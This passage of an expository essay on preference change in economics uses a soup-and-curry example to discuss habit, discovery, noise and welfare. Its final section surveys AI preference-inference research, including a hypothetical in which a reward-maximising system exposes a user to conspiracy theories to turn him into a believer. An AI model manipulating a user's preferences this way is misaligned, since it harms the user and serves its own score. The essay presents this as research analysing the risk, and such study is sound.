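If only the last dish matters and the customer starts with soup, she can have soup every day, switch to curry for good on the second day, or alternate. Starting with curry allows three more records. A theory that allows only 6 records out of a million could easily fail, and so could one that allows 26. But if an observer sees the record first and then lengthens the customer's assumed memory until the theory fits, the theory cannot fail. A function that can treat every day differently has the same problem, because it fits any record. Habit models avoid this by reducing the past to one number, the stock of past consumption, and fixing in advance how it grows and fades.

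### What each kind of model lets vary

We can rank models of repeated choice roughly by how much they let vary.

| What can vary | Why her choices change | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | They don't | She takes different dishes from the same menu |
| Noise | Chance, with fixed probabilities | Her picks match less often when they are further apart |
| Beliefs | She finds out more about the dishes | She switches for good although she already knew both dishes thoroughly |
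| A state, such as habit | The state rises or falls | The state returns to its old level but her choices don't |
| The utility function, by a stated law | Her tastes change as the law describes | Her tastes change at a time or in a direction that the law excludes |
| Everything, with no function at all | She works out a new answer each time | Her earlier choices predict what she takes from new menus |

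The ranking is only rough, because the models can be combined. For example, a customer can learn about curry and still point at the wrong tray. The last row also needs a further check, because someone who always takes the dish that comes first in the alphabet is predictable on new menus too. The observer should check that the predictions still hold after the cook renames the dishes.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* ranks explanations in a similar way. One of its models explains every change in preference by new information. Another also allows changes in the beliefs a person held before the information arrived, and the most general one adds changes in basic desires.

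A law of taste change can be quite specific. In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020) model a person who judges options by some of their attributes and ignores the rest. Whenever an attribute becomes salient, she decides whether it will matter to her from then on. An employer might decide to ignore race, for instance, and a customer who reads about salt might decide that salt should count. The model sets conditions that choice data could violate. If the customer switched from soup to curry when no attribute had newly become salient, the switch would be hard to reconcile with the model.

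It makes sense to start with the model at the top of the table and move down only when the evidence requires it. A model that lets more things vary can nearly always fit a record of choices better, so a better fit alone is a poor reason to prefer it. The model should also predict choices the observer has not yet seen.

### Marking what she has tried

In Ferreira and Gravel's model, the only relevant part of a customer's past is whether she has chosen each dish before. If the model leaves that out, the order of her choices is irrelevant. An observer with shuffled receipts can still check that she always chooses the same dish from the same menu and never chooses, for example, soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup.

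The order matters once we treat curry she has tried and curry she hasn't as two different options. In the most permissive model of preference discovery, the customer can try a new dish at any time and for any reason. But if she chooses a dish she has had before, it must be her favourite of the dishes on the menu that she has tried. A stricter model adds that she arrives with a ranking of the dishes she expects to like. A dish can move up or down this ranking when she first tries it, but nothing else can change.

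Here are three records of five visits to a counter that serves soup (S) and curry (C).

| Record | One fixed ordering | Discovery, any expectations | Discovery, ranked expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSSS | fails | passes | passes |
| SSCSS | fails | passes | fails |
| SCSCS | fails | fails | fails |

The sequences SCSSS and SSCSS (S for soup, C for curry) both contain four soups and one curry, so a test that ignores order cannot distinguish them. The customer with SCSSS may have expected to prefer soup, found it disappointing, tried the curry and liked that even less. The customer with SSCSS chose soup on her second visit, when she had tried only soup. She switched to curry on her third visit although she had tried nothing new in between, so her expectations cannot explain the switch. The customer with SCSCS chose soup on her third visit, after trying both dishes, but went back to curry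 on her fourth.

In a third model, she expects to like all untried dishes equally. If she gives up soup for an untried curry, she must like the soup less than she expects to like a new dish, so she can't then choose soup over an untried salad.

Ferreira and Gravel also model customers who know the future menus. A customer who wants to learn has more reason to try a dish if it will be back next week, while one who is afraid of getting hooked may prefer to try it on its last day, when she can't be tempted again. If she expects new dishes to differ only in whether they will return, her first choice between a returning dish and one on its last day will show which motive is stronger. In practice, she might also choose the dish on its last day just to avoid missing it.

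All these tests leave no room for noise, so a customer can fail them with a single slip. They also assume that one lunch is enough to judge a dish. Ferreira and Gravel suggest that others could relax this assumption by requiring several tries. If a customer needs two lunches to judge each dish, SCSCS passes, because she doesn't finish trying curry until her fourth visit. But as they point out, any record passes if we allow enough tries, so the number has to stay fairly small. An observer should also fix it before looking at the receipts.

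### One estimate or two?

To allow for noise, economists usually estimate probabilities. Consider a customer who takes soup on 4 of her first 8 visits and on 11 of the next 12. In the logit model, her probability of taking soup is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so d = ln(P/(1 − P)),

where d is the utility of soup minus the utility of curry, measured relative to the amount of noise in her choices.

| Visits used | Soups | Share | Estimate of d | Standard error |
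|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 4 | 50% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Last 12 | 11 | 92% | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| All 20 | 15 | 75% | 1.10 | 0.52 |

If her probability never changed, the pooled estimate of 1.10 is the right one, because it uses all the data and has half the standard error of the late estimate. This possibility is hard to dismiss, because if we shuffled her twenty receipts at random, at least four of the five curries would land in the first eight visits about 6% of the time. The evidence for a change is even weaker if the observer looked at the receipts before deciding where to divide them.

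If her probability of choosing soup did change, and the change was complete by the ninth visit, the pooled estimate does not match her probability on any day. The late estimate is then the right one for predicting next month, and it implies about 18 soups in twenty visits instead of 15. It is not very precise, since one more curry among the last twelve lunches would have lowered it from 2.40 to 1.61. The pooled figure of 75% is still the correct share of soup lunches over the whole period, which may be all the cook needs for his accounts.

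Recent choices can also mislead. If she took soup because of a cold spell, an estimate based on her later visits will be wrong by spring. Her early visits are also a better guide to how a similar newcomer will choose in the first week.

Even if d really rose, she may not like soup more than before. Because d is measured relative to noise, it doubles if the noise halves. Less noise could not turn a difference of exactly zero into a preference for soup, but the standard error of 0.71 is large enough that she may well have slightly preferred soup all along and become more careful in acting on that preference.

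In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with more serious choices. They repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session's 60 comparisons included the same six cases, each shown twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case about 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often on cases with more trade-offs.

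Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The more time had passed between two sessions, the less similar a person's two models were. Sixty answers give only a rough model of how someone weighs eight features of a patient, but this imprecision alone would not make the models differ more as time passed. Some participants seemed to have simplified their decisions by considering fewer features, while others varied more erratically. Pooling answers across sessions might suit the erratic participants, but it would obscure the change in those who had begun considering fewer features.

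### Learning or a new taste?

A good estimate of what someone chooses now may not show why her choices changed. For example, suppose a customer values soup at 5 and isn't sure whether the curry will be mild or hot.

| | Chance that curry is mild | Value of mild curry | Value of hot curry | Expected value of curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| After learning | 5/6 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
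| After a taste change | 1/3 | 8 | 6.5 | 7 |

A diner might switch from soup to curry because she learns that the curry is usually mild or because she comes to enjoy the heat. In both cases, the curry's expected value to her rises from 4 to 7, and she would pay the same amount extra for it. No number of choices between soup and this curry could show which explanation is correct.

An experimenter can distinguish learning from a change in taste by telling her which curry she will get. If she has only learned, she will refuse a curry she knows to be hot, because it is worth 2 to her and soup is worth 5. If her taste has changed, she will take it, because it is now worth 6.5. This test works less well when she has never tasted the flavour, because she can't learn from a label what it is like.

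Information can also change tastes. A film about slaughterhouses might put someone off meat, and they might stay off it even after learning that the film was staged. If people stick with a new choice after they stop believing the information that prompted it, this suggests that their tastes have changed.

If people never see how their gambles turn out, they can't learn from the outcomes, so any change in their choices must have another cause. That cause need not be a change in preferences, because people can still learn by thinking. Withholding feedback is also of little use for studying lunch choices, because people find out how the food tastes when they eat it.

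Varying the gap between choices helps identify temporary states. If a customer stays away from a restaurant for a month, boredom should wear off and habit should weaken, but the customer may still remember that the curry is mild. A lasting change in taste would also last through the month, so varying the gap can't distinguish it from learning.

It helps more to give people different experiences first and the same information afterwards. The owner could give free curry for a month to randomly chosen customers and free soup to the rest. He could then tell everyone what is in each dish and have them taste both several times. If the free lunches had affected only their beliefs, the two groups should now choose curry about equally often. A remaining difference would suggest that the lunches had changed their tastes. Without the tasting, a difference might only mean that some of the soup group,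 like Ines, had not tried curry enough to know whether they liked it.

### Which preference counts?

Economists often judge how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. This standard is hard to apply when someone's early and late preferences conflict. For example, if a customer chose soup in January but now chooses curry, and the restaurant owner can afford to keep only one of the two dishes, it is unclear which one would leave the customer better off.

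If her choices were only noisy, the owner should consider all of them without giving either month special weight. If she has learned more about the dishes, her late preference is normally the better guide, because in January she wanted a good lunch but was mistaken about which dish would give her one. But late choices aren't always well informed. Ines has chosen soup for years, yet she would be better off if the owner kept the curry and persuaded her to try it.

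Changes in taste are harder to evaluate because a person's earlier and later preferences may conflict. Stigler and Becker avoid this conflict by assuming that one utility function covers both periods. They conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than she would have been if someone had stopped her. This follows because a person with a fixed utility function who foresees everything will choose what is best by that function. If heroin instead changed what she cares about, her later self might wish that someone had stopped her, and her earlier choice would not prove that wish mistaken. Her purchases can fit either description, so they cannot establish whether she is better off.

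A cautious answer is to intervene only when both the early and the late preference favour it. The owner could safely offer better bread, which the customer would have liked in January and would like now. But the rule doesn't help the owner choose between soup and curry, and it favours leaving things as they are, good or bad.

He might also consider how her taste changed. If she came to like curry while both dishes were available, her preference seems to deserve more weight than if she came to like it because he had stopped serving soup. But people get many of their tastes from whatever happened to be served at home, and few would give them up if they learned this, so an accidental origin is not enough to discredit a preference. It is more worrying if she would reject the preference once she knew where it came from.

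### Machines that infer preferences

Programmers who want a machine to infer what someone wants have to make these assumptions explicit. They usually represent her preferences by a reward function, which scores each outcome, and have the machine look for the function that best explains her choices. In 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman extended this approach to people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, so the machine doesn't have to treat every reversal as a new preference. In 2019, Chan and colleagues studied a machine that assists someone who is still learning by trial which options she likes. Both groups kept the reward function fixed.

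*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preferences as a reward function that can change, partly in response to what the system does. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur will convert him if it has three or more rounds. A system that uses only his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he starts as a believer, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function Bob could come to have, which in his case rules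 out everything except doing nothing.

Later work has extended the problem more than it has solved it. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a machine should follow someone's earlier or later moral judgement depends on why the judgement changed, which is hard to learn from choice data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants designed to satisfy a user's current preferences also treat those preferences as fixed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will influence preferences whatever their designers intend, so designers should govern that influence instead of looking for a fixed target. They want people's values to develop in ways that people endorse on reflection, that rest on good evidence and that limit manipulation. Endorsement alone would not protect Bob, who approves of conspiracy theories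 once he believes them. The other conditions might, but somebody would have to decide what counts as good evidence or manipulation, and Bob would probably judge both differently before and after he came to believe the theories.
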